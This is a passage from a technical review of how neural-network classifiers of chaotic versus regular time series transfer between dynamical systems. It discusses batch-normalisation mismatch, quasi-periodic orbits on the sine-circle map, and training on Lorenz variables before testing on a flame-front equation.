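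The fully convolutional network has three convolutional layers, with kernels of 8, 5 and 3 steps and 64, 128 and 64 channels. It averages each channel over time and chooses the label from these averages. The residual network has nine convolutional layers in three blocks, with shortcuts that add each block's input to its output. Both networks apply batch normalisation after every convolution.

The large-kernel network has two convolutional layers, each with five channels and kernels 100 steps long. It keeps the larger of every two neighbouring values and passes these to a fully connected layer of 100 units. During training it randomly switches off half of the values to reduce overfitting. It has no batch normalisation.

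### Accuracy on the two maps

The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Network | Convolutional | Batch normalisation | Logistic map | Sine-circle map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow network | no | no | 99.5% | 64.9% |
| Multilayer perceptron | no | no | 83.4% | 60.2% |
| Fully convolutional network | yes | yes | 95.3% | 54.0% |
| Residual network | yes | yes | 96.7% | 44.8% |
| Large-kernel network | yes | no | 98.8% | 89.8% |
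| Always "regular" | | | 76% | 65% |

The shallow network scored highest on the logistic map but almost exactly matched the constant guess on the sine-circle map, so a high score on the source system did not predict success on the target.

The multilayer perceptron had not learned the logistic map well, since its score of 83.4% was only seven points above the baseline. The team trained it for ten passes through the data, whereas Barrio and colleagues trained a network of the same size for up to 2,000 passes and reached 97.9% on a balanced test. The perceptron's poor result on the sine-circle map may therefore be due more to short training than to a failure to transfer.

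The residual network scored 44.8%, much worse than a constant guess, so it mistook many regular series for chaotic ones. The share of regular series it misclassified lies between 31%, if it got every chaotic series wrong, and 85%, if it got every chaotic series right. Accuracy alone cannot narrow this range.

The large-kernel network's success has held up in a second laboratory. Corbetta and de Jong trained a close variant on logistic-map series, and their per-class scores work out to about 82% overall on the sine-circle map, 23 points above their baseline. More than half of the variant's errors fell on one small group of orbits. The next section discusses these orbits and what the network had learned.

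### How batch normalisation works

Boullé and colleagues attribute the failure of the fully convolutional and residual networks to batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015) to speed up training. During training, the layer normalises each channel by subtracting its mean over the current batch and dividing by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. It also keeps a running average of the means and variances.

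At test time the layer uses these stored averages instead of the test batch's statistics, so that the network's output for one series doesn't depend on which other series are in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy point out that, with fixed statistics, the layer is a linear transform.

Suppose a channel had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 in training, but has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on a new system. The layer still subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.2. The new values come out with a mean of (0.8 − 0.5)/0.2 = 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, instead of the 0 and 1 that the next layer was trained on.

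The next layer in both networks is a ReLU. If we ignore the learned scale and shift and assume that the values follow a bell curve, half of them are negative in training, and the ReLU sets these to zero. On the new system, zero lies three standard deviations below the mean, so the ReLU changes only about one value in a thousand. If the channel belongs to the last convolutional layer of the fully convolutional network, its average over time is about 0.4 in training and 1.5 on the new system, so the final decision rests on a number nearly four times as large as usual. If the channel's mean instead shifted down to 0.2, the mean before the ReLU would be −1.5, and the ReLU would erase almost the whole channel.

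Boullé and colleagues argue that something like this happened. After the convolutions, the sine-circle series can have a different mean and variance from the logistic series, so the stored values are wrong for the sine-circle series.

### Whether batch normalisation caused the failures

The mechanism is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that it was the cause. The shallow network and the multilayer perceptron have no batch normalisation and also failed, so leaving the layer out is not enough for good transfer. Only the large-kernel network is both convolutional and free of batch normalisation, so these two properties may both matter. But it also differs from the other convolutional networks in depth, kernel length, number of channels and how it combines the channels at the end, and these differences could also explain the results. The team never removed the layer from the fully convolutional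 network or added it to the large-kernel one. They also report no means or variances from inside the networks, so the size of the mismatch is unknown.

The fully convolutional and residual networks have 64 to 128 channels per layer, and that alone might explain why they failed. Adding channels to the large-kernel network lowered its accuracy on the sine-circle map from 85% to about 65%, the level of a constant guess, even though it had no batch normalisation.

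The team offers two nearly opposite explanations for this fall, that a larger network struggles to converge in ten passes through the data and that a small number of channels avoids overfitting. A network that had not converged would also do badly on the logistic map, while an overfitted one would do well there, but the paper shows only the sine-circle scores for this test.

In the July 2019 draft, Boullé and colleagues instead credited the long kernels, calling them necessary to overcome overfitting. They later varied the kernel length from 5 to 100 steps and found that accuracy stayed between 80% and 90%, which rules out that explanation. Some scores also changed between the two versions, even though each is an average of five runs. On the sine-circle map, the large-kernel network rose from 83.5% to 89.8% and the residual network fell from 54.6% to 44.8%. Gaps of ten points or less in the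 table therefore mean little, but the large-kernel network's 25-point lead over the next best is too large to dismiss as this kind of variation.

Paul (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Bangladeshi Rice Leaf Disease Classifiers*, trained three kinds of convolutional network to recognise rice diseases and tested them within and across three collections of photographs. Their average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.72 within a collection and 0.44 across collections. DINOv2, a pretrained transformer that stores no batch statistics, scored 0.72 and 0.45 with a simple classifier on top. The drop between collections was therefore not mainly due to the means and variances stored by batch normalization.

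### Stored statistics in other networks

In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) ran the kind of controlled test that the chaos experiment lacks. They tested image classifiers on photographs with noise, blur and other corruptions. The values inside the networks moved outside their training range, and predictions got worse as the distance grew. The researchers then kept the trained weights but recomputed the batch normalization means and variances on each batch of test images, which moved the internal values back towards their training range and improved accuracy. Since the normalization layers were still in place, the harm had come from the means and variances stored during training.

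Another test used fresh statistics in the last normalisation layer and stored statistics in all the others. The network did worse than when all of them used stored statistics. A mismatch in an early layer passes through all the later ones, and correcting the last layer does not undo it.

Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026), in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*, trained image networks on one type of image after another, such as photographs and then paintings. They let the network adapt to unlabelled images of the next type, mostly by re-estimating the batch statistics. Accuracy on the new type rose from 30.4% to 56.4%, compared with 71.5% for a network trained on labelled examples of that type, so adapting without labels closed about three fifths of the gap. But accuracy on the earlier types fell from 50.6% to 39.3%, because the network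 normalised the old images with statistics from the new ones. Nearly all of this loss disappeared when each batch contained one type of image and was normalised with its own statistics.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) comes closer still to the missing experiment, because it changes the normalisation layer before training. It compares batch normalisation with group normalisation, which computes its statistics from groups of channels within a single example and so stores none. Switching to group normalisation and rescaling the weights raised the transfer score by 10.11 points and left performance on the original data about the same. But this changed two things at once, and the researchers credit a different effect: in a batch-normalised network, the examples of each class bunch together more tightly, which leaves less information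 for use on other data.

### Re-estimating the statistics on a new system

Re-estimation seems like an easy remedy because it needs no labels and no change to the weights. In the worked example, the layer would subtract 0.8 and divide by 0.1, which would return the values to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (2026) states that the correction is exact only if the new system shifts and stretches the channel's values without otherwise changing them.

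Results on measured time series are mixed. Touko, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition*, trained a convolutional network to recognise seven hand grasps from the electrical signals of forearm muscles. Its accuracy was between 79% and 86% within the training sessions, but at most 56.7% in later sessions, when the electrodes sat slightly differently. Re-estimating the statistics raised accuracy in the later sessions to about 69%. Wimpff, Zerfowski and Yang (2025), in *Tailoring deep learning for real-time brain-computer interfaces*, applied the same method to brain signals from people who imagined moving their left or right hand. Across two data sets, its effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.9.

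The new statistics are only as good as the sample behind them. Touko and colleagues mixed old and new:

statistic used = (1 − α) · stored value + α · new estimate

With 7 or 14 repetitions of a gesture, the new estimates were reliable. With two or four, a large α made the network worse, because such a short recording contains an unrepresentative mix of grasps. With a tenth of a repetition, there was almost no gain. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, describes several methods that mix the old and new statistics in a similar way, and lists small batches as a weakness of the approach. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapt in the Wild* that batch normalisation also made adaptation unstable when the test data mixed several kinds of change or when some classes were much more common than others. Networks with group normalisation were more stable, but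 some ended up giving every input the same label.

Re-estimation can reduce accuracy when the stored statistics were adequate. Nado and colleagues tested a network on new photographs that other researchers had collected in the same way as the original test set. Accuracy fell from 62.0% to 58.3% when the network used statistics from the test batches instead of the stored ones.

Another problem is that the class shares differ between the two maps. Suppose a channel has the value 2 for every chaotic series and 0 for every regular one, on both maps. The logistic data are 24% chaotic, so the stored mean is 0.48 and the standard deviation 0.85. The sine-circle data are 35% chaotic, so the new mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.95. Normalizing with the stored statistics gives 1.78 for a chaotic series and −0.56 for a regular one. Normalizing with the new statistics gives 1.36 and −0.73. Both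 values have moved towards the "regular" side, although neither class has changed.

Paul found signs of this effect in the rice photographs. Re-estimation lowered the F1 score of one network, ResNet50, in all six transfers, by 0.119 on average. A second network's score fell by 0.060, and the third's rose by 0.013. The harm tended to be greater when the proportions of the diseases differed more between the two collections (rank correlation 0.62). This correlation is based on 18 results from only six pairs of collections, so the link is plausible but not firm.

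Keeping separate statistics for each source of data avoids some of these problems. For networks trained on many collections of time series, *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) proposes a separate batch normalisation layer for each collection, with a switch that selects the right one based on where a series comes from. Li Combeau and colleagues instead estimate the source from simple statistics of each image and weight the adaptation accordingly, which kept accuracy at 55.1% on the new type of image and raised it to 58.6% on the earlier ones. Both methods need data from the target system, unlike changing the input so that its level and scale no longer matter, as in the section on time series turned into pictures.

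Re-estimating the stored means and variances would be easy to try on the sine-circle map, because thousands of unlabelled series from that one system are available. If the fully convolutional and residual networks then scored well above 65%, the stored statistics were a large part of the problem. If not, the number of channels or the training data would be the likelier cause. Re-estimation cannot make up for the lack of quasi-periodic orbits in the training data, since the logistic map has none.

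## Quasi-periodic orbits mistaken for chaos

To measure the effect of this gap in the training data, Corbetta and de Jong trained the large-kernel network on the logistic map and tested it on the sine-circle map. They scored it separately on chaotic orbits, periodic orbits, and quasi-periodic orbits, which are regular but never repeat. It labelled only 4.5% of the quasi-periodic orbits correctly.

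### Accuracy by kind of orbit

Their network is similar to the one that averaged 89.8% for Boullé and colleagues. The main difference is that its kernels move along the series two steps at a time. The logistic training data had values of μ packed densely around the onset of chaos, and training continued until accuracy reached 97.5%.

| Kind of orbit | Share of logistic data | Accuracy on logistic data | Share of sine-circle data | Accuracy on sine-circle data |
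|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaotic | 46% | 98% | 41% | 88% |
| Periodic | 45% | 98% | 49% | 93% |
| Regular, non-periodic | 9% | 94% | 10% | 4.5% |

Multiplying each share by its accuracy gives the overall score on the sine-circle map:

0.41 × 0.88 + 0.49 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.045 = 0.361 + 0.456 + 0.005 = 0.82

This group makes up a tenth of the data, so it can lower overall accuracy by at most ten points, and it lowers it by 9.6. The other nine tenths account for the remaining 8.3 points of error. Someone who saw only the 82% accuracy would probably conclude that the network had transferred fairly well and made scattered mistakes.

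Balanced accuracy does not reveal the problem either. Periodic orbits outnumber quasi-periodic ones five to one, so the network is right on 78% of all regular orbits. Averaging that with its 88% accuracy on chaotic orbits gives a balanced accuracy of 83%.

The failure is also consistent. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 point on regular non-periodic orbits, compared with 5 points on periodic orbits and 9 points on chaotic orbits.

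### Where the quasi-periodic orbits lie

The sine-circle map has a winding number, the average fraction of a turn that the point advances per step. When this number is close to a simple fraction, the map tends to lock into a periodic orbit. *Circular-like Maps* obtains Ω = 0.606661 by running the map for a million steps, measuring the winding number, and adjusting Ω until the winding number equals the golden mean, about 0.618. This choice favours quasi-periodic motion because the golden mean is the hardest irrational number to approximate with fractions.

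Afsar, Bagci and Tirnakli (2013), in *Renormalized entropy for one dimensional discrete maps*, compared three values of Ω using a measure of order that fluctuates when the motion is quasi-periodic. At Ω = 0.606661 the fluctuations lasted from μ = 0 to μ = 1, but they stopped at μ = 0.80 for Ω = 0.5925 and at μ = 0.95 for Ω = 0.6117. The size of the group on which the network fails therefore depends on the Ω and the range of μ that the experimenters chose. If they had tested only values of μ below 1, the same network would presumably have been wrong most of the time.

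Transfer is easier for the network when μ is between 3.19 and 3.81, about an eighth of the tested range. Afsar and colleagues found that in this range the map goes through the same sequence of period doublings and chaos as the logistic map, so the target system behaves much like the source.

Values of μ from 0 to 1 are a fifth of the range from 0 to 5, so close to 20% of the series should be quasi-periodic. But in the table, Corbetta and de Jong count only 10% as regular and non-periodic. Some of the rest are periodic, because the map locks at certain values of μ even below 1. Others may be mislabeled "chaotic", the error that Boullé and colleagues found when they relied on the exponent alone. If so, the network was marked correct for calling those orbits chaotic, and the 4.5% understates how many quasi-periodic orbits it got wrong.

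### Repetition as a cue

The 4.5% would be expected if the network relied on repetition, which is an excellent cue on the logistic map but a spurious one on the sine-circle map. Signs of which hospital took the image can mislead a chest X-ray classifier in the same way.

The table seems to contradict this, because 9% of the logistic orbits are regular and non-periodic, and the network classified 94% of them correctly. In an appendix, Corbetta and de Jong cut each of these series into consecutive chunks of length k and looked for the k that minimised the average difference between neighbouring chunks. The difference is zero for a series that repeats every k steps. For most of these orbits it was tiny at some small k, so they were nearly periodic.

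At μ = 3, an orbit of the logistic map can be regular and almost repeat without ever repeating exactly. It approaches the constant value 2/3 more and more slowly. After 10,000 steps it is still about 0.002 away and jumps from one side of 2/3 to the other at each step. By then, values two steps apart differ by less than a millionth, so the series is very nearly a cycle of two.

A quasi-periodic orbit never gets closer to repeating in this way. At μ = 0, the point on the sine-circle map moves 0.6067 of a turn at every step. After five steps it has made three turns and is 0.033 of a turn past its start. After ten it is 0.067 past, and it continues until it has visited the whole circle. The two groups in the table have the same name and nearly the same share, but their orbits behave differently. Comparing class shares would have suggested that the training data covered the test data.

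The network's accuracy on the logistic group fits this account. It was close to 100% where the best k was a power of two below 256. These periods are the most common in the training data because the map reaches chaos by repeated period doubling. For other values of k, accuracy was high only when k was small, where the orbits resembled short cycles, and it fell as k grew.

A 500-step series contains evidence that a quasi-periodic orbit is regular. At μ = 0, values five steps apart always differ by 0.033 on the circle, however long the orbit runs. On the logistic map at μ = 3.8, orbits that start 0.019 apart, at 0.500 and 0.519, are 0.247 apart after ten steps. A network that used the growth of gaps as its cue would handle both maps. But the repetition cue already gives about 98% on logistic data, so training puts little pressure on a network to learn the gap cue. Corbetta and de Jong inferred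 the repetition cue from the pattern of successes and errors. They did not run the more direct test of altering the repetition in a series while keeping everything else the same.

The cue the networks use is also narrower than repetition in general. In another appendix, two trained networks classified series that alternate between two values, for every possible pair of values. In the logistic data, such pairs lie on a single curve. The networks gave wrong answers far from that curve, even though the series repeated exactly. Swapping the two values could also change the answer. The networks had learned to recognise roughly the kinds of repetition that occur on the logistic map, which was enough for most periodic orbits on the sine-circle map.

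### How a period passes through the network

A convolutional network can pick up repetition easily. A kernel's output at any position depends only on the 100 input values it covers, so if the input repeats every k steps, the activations (the values inside the network) do too. Input that never repeats generally gives activations that never repeat.

A kernel with weights 1 and −1 subtracts from each value the one after it. On the logistic cycle 0.501, 0.875, 0.383, 0.827, it outputs −0.374, 0.492, −0.444, 0.326, repeating with period 4. If the kernel moves two steps at a time, it skips every other output and leaves −0.374, −0.444, repeating with period 2. Corbetta and de Jong prove that, for an infinitely long series, a step of s changes a period k to k/s if s divides k, and otherwise leaves it at k.

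Their network halves an even period up to three times, once in each of its two convolutional layers and once in the pooling layer, which keeps the larger of every two neighbouring values. Next it places the values of the five channels side by side in one long list, which multiplies the period by five. An orbit of period k should thus produce a list of period

5k / 2^i

where i is the number of times 2 divides k, up to three. Orbits of period 2, 4 and 8 all give a list of period 5. Period 3 gives 15, and period 16 gives 10.

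The length of the series limits which periods can show up. Only 25 of the original 500 positions remain after pooling, so a pattern must repeat within 12 positions to appear twice. An orbit of period 96 meets this condition because three halvings reduce its period to 12, but an orbit of period 13 does not, because 13 is odd and no layer shortens it. In the input to the last two layers, which combine all the positions into a decision, the period-13 orbit is therefore no more repetitive than a chaotic one.

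Training can shorten a period further. In the example, a ReLU sets −0.374 and −0.444 to zero, so the cycle of two becomes constant. With the weights reversed to −1 and 1, the outputs are 0.374 and 0.444, and the cycle remains. The formula therefore describes a typical untrained network and gives an upper bound on the period of a trained one.

### The period matrix in 250 trained networks

Corbetta and de Jong summarised each network in a table they call its period matrix, which records the period of the internal list for each orbit period from 2 to 48. They then trained 250 networks with the same design from different random starting weights.

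The most common matrix, A, appeared in 32% of the networks. No other matrix appeared in more than 4%. A is exactly the matrix the formula predicts for an untrained network. Of the networks with A, 56% ended with an accuracy between 55% and 60%. Since 54% of the logistic series are regular, these networks did little better than they would have by always guessing "regular". Among the networks with other matrices, the middle half scored between 94% and 98%.

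After training, about 80 of the 250 networks still passed periods on as they had before, and about 45 of those had learned almost nothing. The researchers suggest that the matrix could be used to identify poor networks in advance. They also argue that a network gains nothing from preserving a property it had before training.

However, the training failure may be what causes a network to keep matrix A. A network whose training stalls early has changed little, so it would probably keep its original matrix. Keeping matrix A is also not always harmful, since 44% of the networks that had it scored outside the 55–60% band. A score of 55–60% on the source system is easy to spot without a period matrix.

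The networks that performed well had shorter internal periods than untrained ones, but many different matrices worked equally well, and the team could not say what the good ones had in common. Corbetta and de Jong also do not report how each group did on the sine-circle map. The 250 networks show how repetition passes through this design and how often its training fails. It is still unknown whether some matrices help a network transfer better than others.

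### Training on the sine-circle map itself

Missing data alone does not explain the 4.5%. When Corbetta and de Jong trained the network on the sine-circle map, its accuracy never exceeded 80% even on the training series, so this failure did not involve extrapolation.

A rule that called every repeating series regular and every other series chaotic would be right on all the periodic and chaotic orbits, which make up 90% of this data set. Boullé and colleagues obtained a similar score, 89.8%, but did not break it down by kind of orbit. The network trained on the logistic map scored 82% on the sine-circle series, and a network trained directly on those series did worse than one that had not been trained on them.

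Weights that give this design more than 80% accuracy therefore exist, but training did not find them. Corbetta and de Jong attribute this to the labelling. They think the network could separate regular from chaotic orbits only if the regular ones were first divided into periodic and non-periodic. Mislabelled orbits could also contribute, but probably not enough to explain the result. If 20% of the series were quasi-periodic and half of those were labelled chaotic, a network could still reach about 90% by giving all the quasi-periodic series the same label. Training may also have been unstable, since variants of the design trained erratically on the logistic data until the team changed the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment.

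As evidence for the labelling explanation, they removed the periodic orbits of the sine-circle map and trained the network on the rest, some regular and some chaotic. Its accuracy exceeded 80% and was perfect on the subset they examined most closely. Five channels and 500 steps are therefore enough to tell quasi-periodic from chaotic series on this map. They did not train a network with three labels on the full data, which would have tested their explanation more directly.

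### Comparison with a direct estimate of the Lyapunov exponent

Corbetta and de Jong compared the network trained on non-periodic orbits with a method that estimates the exponent from the data alone. The method plots each value against the next, which traces the graph of the unknown rule. Savitzky–Golay filtering, a smoothing technique, then fits a polynomial to each small group of neighbouring points and calculates its slope. The estimated exponent is the average logarithm of these slopes.

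Two points from the logistic orbit at μ = 3.8 show how to estimate a slope from data. The first point, 0.230, leads to 0.673, and the second, 0.249, leads to 0.710. The slope between them is 0.037/0.019, or about 1.95, while the true slope halfway between is 1.98. Errors of this size hardly matter when the exponent is 0.43, but they can change the label of a quasi-periodic orbit, whose exponent is zero.

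The comparison used orbits whose exponent had settled to four decimal places, and the team labeled each orbit by the rounded value. As a third method, they computed the exponent from the exact equation over the same 500 steps. Each method's score is its precision, the share of its answers for a given class that were right.

| Method | Needs the equation | Precision for "chaotic" | Precision for "regular" |
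|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on non-periodic orbits | no | 100% | 100% |
| Exponent from exact slopes, 500 steps | yes | 100% | 99% |
| Exponent from estimated slopes | no | 100% | 93% |

The network did better than the estimated slopes and at least as well as the exact ones. The researchers conclude that it uses qualitative properties of the series and does not reconstruct the exponent. The advantage appears only where exponents are very small. On orbits whose exponent had settled to two decimal places, all three methods were nearly perfect. At five decimal places, too few orbits remained for a reliable comparison.

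The comparison was not quite even, because the network had trained on orbits from the map on which it was tested, while the slope method used no training and works on any one-dimensional map. Training may also have given the network another substitute for the exponent. When μ is below 1, the sine term changes each step by at most 0.159 of a turn, so every step is between 0.45 and 0.77 of a turn, and successive values on the list are never closer than 0.23. In chaotic orbits at larger μ, they can be closer. A network could learn that successive values are never close in a regular non-periodic orbit, score perfectly on this map, and fail on another. Corbetta and de Jong did not test this network on a third map, so there is no evidence either way.

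### One label for unlike behaviour

Periodic and quasi-periodic series are both labelled "regular", but as lists of numbers they have little else in common. A quasi-periodic series looks more like a chaotic one, since neither ever repeats. A network trained on both maps therefore has to check first whether a series repeats and then, if it doesn't, whether nearby values separate. For the logistic map, the first check is enough.

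Some later work keeps two labels and includes quasi-periodic orbits in the training data. Saltas and Lukes-Gerakopoulos (2024), in *A deep classifier of chaos and order in Hamiltonian systems*, deliberately put these orbits in the regular class and trained on a map of a kicked pendulum. Ten networks averaged about 85% accuracy on a different map, with classes of equal size. A single "regular" label evidently works when the training data cover the kinds of orbit it includes. In systems of this type, though, most regular orbits are quasi-periodic, so the class is less mixed than on the sine-circle map.

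Other researchers use finer classes than regular and chaotic. *A Deep Learning Framework for Identifying Weakly Chaotic, Strongly Chaotic, Resonant* (2025) separates two kinds of regular orbit and two kinds of chaotic orbit, and reports more than 99% accuracy on the same system at parameter values held out of training. In *Deep learning for classifying dynamical states from time series via recurrence plots*, Mohan, Ambika and Meena (2025) make quasi-periodic series one of seven classes and train networks on recurrence plots, which are images made from the series. Their own network correctly classified 96 of 100 quasi-periodic test series and labelled the other four chaotic. Two standard image networks trained on the same plots correctly classified 67 and 66.

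A separate label therefore helps only if the network can also distinguish quasi-periodic orbits from chaos, and these scores come from systems in the training data, at new parameter values. Mohan and colleagues also tested their network on three simulated systems it had never seen. It classified all three correctly, but two were chaotic and the third was hyperchaotic (chaotic in more than one direction), so the test included no quasi-periodic orbits.

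## A network trained on the Lorenz equations and tested on a flame-front equation

In their second experiment, Boullé and colleagues trained a network on the Lorenz system and tested it on an equation for flame fronts. The training data again lacked a type of behaviour, as the logistic data had lacked quasi-periodic orbits. This time the source system did contain the missing behaviour, but in a variable they had not used for training.

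### The Lorenz equations

The heated fluid of the Lorenz system turns over in rolls, which three equations describe:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(r − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − bz

Here dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The variable x is the speed at which a roll turns, with a sign for the direction. The variable y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the temperature profile from bottom to top departs from a straight line. With the usual values σ = 10, b = 8/3 and r = 28, the system is chaotic. The orbit circles one of two centres for an irregular number of turns, crosses to the other, and later crosses back, tracing a shape like a pair of wings. The centres lie at x = y = ±8.49, with z = 27.

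One run gives three series, and all three carry the same label because the label describes the orbit. The Lorenz equations are continuous in time, so whoever makes the data must choose how often to record a value. Barrio and colleagues recorded one every 0.1 time units, or about seven per turn at r = 28. With a shorter interval, the same orbit would appear to change more slowly in the network's input.

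### Training on x and testing on y and z

Boullé and colleagues trained their five network designs on the x series alone and then tested them on all three variables. The large-kernel network again generalised best. Two thirds of the series are chaotic, so a classifier that always answered "chaotic" would score 67%. That share is typical of the Lorenz system when r varies over a wide range. In the raw Lorenz training data of Barrio and colleagues, 7,907 of 11,998 series (66%) were chaotic.

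| Variable tested | Large-kernel network trained on x | Points above always "chaotic" |
|---|---|---|
| x | 98.6% | 32 |
| y | 95.4% | 28 |
| z | 78.2% | 11 |

The network's 78.2% accuracy on z is less impressive when compared with the baseline. It misclassified 21.8% of the z series. That would be about two thirds of the regular series if all the errors were on regular series, or a third of the chaotic series if they were all on chaotic ones.

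The first Lorenz equation explains why y is easy. Rearranged, it gives

y = x + (1/σ) · dx/dt

With σ = 10, y equals x plus a tenth of x's rate of change, which makes x a smoothed copy of y with a slight lag. Both variables change sign when the orbit switches wings, and both oscillate around the same two values, so a network that has learned what x looks like has nearly learned what y looks like.

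The variable z does not change sign when x and y do. If (x, y, z) is an orbit, so is (−x, −y, z), because the sign changes cancel in all three equations. Orbits starting at (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, 1) are therefore always on opposite wings but have identical z series. Carroll (2018), in *Testing Dynamical System Variables for Reconstruction*, measured how this affects reconstruction. He drove a fixed network of 100 randomly connected units with one Lorenz variable and fitted a weighted sum of the units' outputs to another variable. A program that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.

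| Variable supplied | Variable to recover | Error |
|---|---|---|
| x | y | 0.0006 |
| y | x | 0.0002 |
| x | z | 0.0012 |
| z | x | 0.85 |
| z | y | 0.88 |

The z series contains the information needed for the label. It loses the sign of x, but it still shows whether the orbit is chaotic, because each peak of z very nearly determines the next one and small differences between peaks grow when the orbit is chaotic. Boullé and colleagues later trained a network on z with good results. The 78.2% is better explained by the weights, which were fitted to x and then applied to series of a different shape.

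### What min-max normalisation removes

At r = 28, x runs from about −19 to 19 and z from about 1 to 48. Without normalisation, a z series would lie mostly outside the range of the training data, and the network might fail for that reason alone. Min-max normalisation prevents this mismatch in range, but it also removes the special position of zero, so a network can no longer use the sign of x to determine the direction of the roll.

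Normalisation preserves the shape of each series. Afterwards, x circles a value near 0.28 for a few turns, then one near 0.72, while z oscillates about a single value near 0.55. The irregular alternation between two levels would be a useful cue for chaos in x, but z has no equivalent. Boullé and colleagues did not test whether the network used this cue, though it would account for the seventeen-point drop between y and z.

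The formula also preserves the speed of an oscillation, because it rescales the values but not time. This mattered more on the flame-front equation than the difference in shape did.

Barrio and colleagues avoided the problem of switching variables by giving their networks x, y and z together, each normalised separately. They trained a recurrent network, which reads a series one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps, on two lines of parameter values. Its labels matched those from the computed exponents on more than 97% of a plane with r up to 350 and σ up to 60, and on almost 98% of another with r fixed at 28. All the designs misclassified some orbits, including a periodic orbit with a very long period and a chaotic orbit whose successive loops hardly differed. In both cases, the 1,000 recorded values contain little of the behaviour that distinguishes periodic from chaotic orbits.

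### The Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and its energy

The network was tested on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. According to *Half a century of the theory of synchronization* (2026), the equation first appeared in work on turbulence in the phases of an oscillating medium, and a year later Sivashinsky independently found that it describes a weakly unstable flame front. Its state is a curve, the slope u of the flame front at every point along a line, whereas the state of the Lorenz system is three numbers.

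Three effects compete. Long ripples in the front grow of their own accord, short ripples die out, and a third effect passes energy from the long ripples to the short ones, which stops the growth. In rescaled units, a small ripple with k radians per unit length grows at the rate

k² − k⁴

This is positive only when k is below 1, that is, when the ripple is longer than 2π (about 6.28). If the ends of the line join into a ring, only ripples that fit around it a whole number of times can exist. On a ring shorter than 6.28, every ripple dies out and the front goes flat. On a ring of length 22, ripples of length 22, 11 and 7.3 grow, and those of length 5.5 and below decay.

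After rescaling, the equation's only control parameter is the length of the system. As the length increases, chaotic motion of increasingly high dimension appears, and in a long enough system the front is chaotic in both space and time. For any finite length, the one-dimensional equation's chaos is equivalent to that of a set of ordinary differential equations, the same type of equations as the Lorenz system. A flame front is therefore more similar to the three-variable Lorenz system than it may seem, at least while the front is short.

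The network can read only a single time series, so Boullé and colleagues gave it the front's energy instead of the whole curve. The energy at each moment is the square of u added up along the line, which is zero for a flat front and large for a wrinkled one. This number omits much of the information about the front. For example, a ripple that travels round the ring without changing shape has constant energy, although every point on the front keeps moving. Mirroring the front, which replaces u(x) with −u(−x), also gives another solution with the same energy. The Lorenz variable z is similarly unchanged by the symmetry of the Lorenz equations, whereas the Lorenz variable x changes sign.

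### Accuracy by parameter interval

The large-kernel network, trained on the x series of the Lorenz system, classified 94.4% of the flame-front equation's energy series correctly. The team also scored it separately on intervals of the equation's parameter, each with one type of behaviour. It classified 99.8% of the chaotic series correctly, but only 54.8% of the series in an interval of slow periodic oscillations. That is close to random guessing, and always answering "regular" would have scored 100% there.

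This is hard to see in the overall score because the interval holds at most 12% of the series (5.6 divided by 45.2), and it would hold that much only if all the network's errors fell there.

Boullé and colleagues traced the failure to the training data. The x series lack the slow oscillations found in the z series, so the researchers trained the same network on z.

| Training variable | Slow periodic interval | All energy series |
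|---|---|---|
| x | 54.8% | 94.4% |
| z | 95.6% | 98.7% |

The score rose by 40.8 points in the interval and 4.3 points overall. If the scores elsewhere stayed the same, the interval contains about a tenth of the series, and the slow oscillations caused 4.8 of the 5.6 points that the first network lost.

The length of the kernels may explain why speed matters so much. A kernel 100 steps long covers two cycles of an oscillation that takes 50 steps, but only a tenth of a cycle of one that takes 1,000. A tenth of a cycle is nearly a straight line, and training on x does little to make the weights respond to such gradual slopes. An oscillation that completes only one or two cycles in the whole series also has hardly any repetition to detect.

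Symmetry may also have helped. Neither z nor the energy changes when the orbit or the front is replaced by its mirror image, so the two signals may be similar for reasons unrelated to speed. A cleaner experiment would keep x and record it at shorter intervals, which would add slow oscillations to the training set and change little else.

### Coverage against quantity

Boullé and colleagues also varied the number of training series. About 500 were enough for a median accuracy above 90%, far fewer than the 3,300 or so logistic series on which the networks trained. This is probably because neighbouring parameter values mostly give similar orbits, so once the grid is fine enough to include each type of behaviour, further series add little new information.

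More x series could not have closed the rest of the gap, because none of them would have contained a slow oscillation. A network that correctly classifies 54.8% of one tenth of the data and all of the rest scores about 95%. Changing the variable raised accuracy above that limit without adding any orbits.

*Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) separates the variety of training data from its quantity more strictly, and on a much larger scale. Lai and colleagues trained a forecasting network on about 20,000 chaotic systems, which they made by randomly altering and coupling 129 published ones. They then built eight training sets of equal total length, ranging from one run of each of the 20,000 systems to 128 runs of each of 156 systems. On 9,300 systems that were in none of the sets, forecasts improved steadily with the number of different training systems. They suggest that extra runs of one system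 keep refining the estimate of how often its orbit visits each region, but after a while reveal nothing new about the orbit's overall form.

Their network also forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, although its training set contained only ordinary differential equations with three variables. It reproduced the merging of flame fronts and had lower errors than the networks they compared it with, including two trained on the beginning of the series being forecast. Unlike the classifier, it receives several variables together. A system's speed was also less of an obstacle, because the researchers had adjusted the length and spacing of every training run in advance to match the system's dominant timescale. This is a more general solution than finding a Lorenz variable that happens to be slow.

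They deliberately filtered out periodic and quasi-periodic runs, however, so the 20,000 systems vary widely but are all chaotic. The lack of regular orbits would be the collection's worst gap if it were used to train a classifier that must also recognise them.

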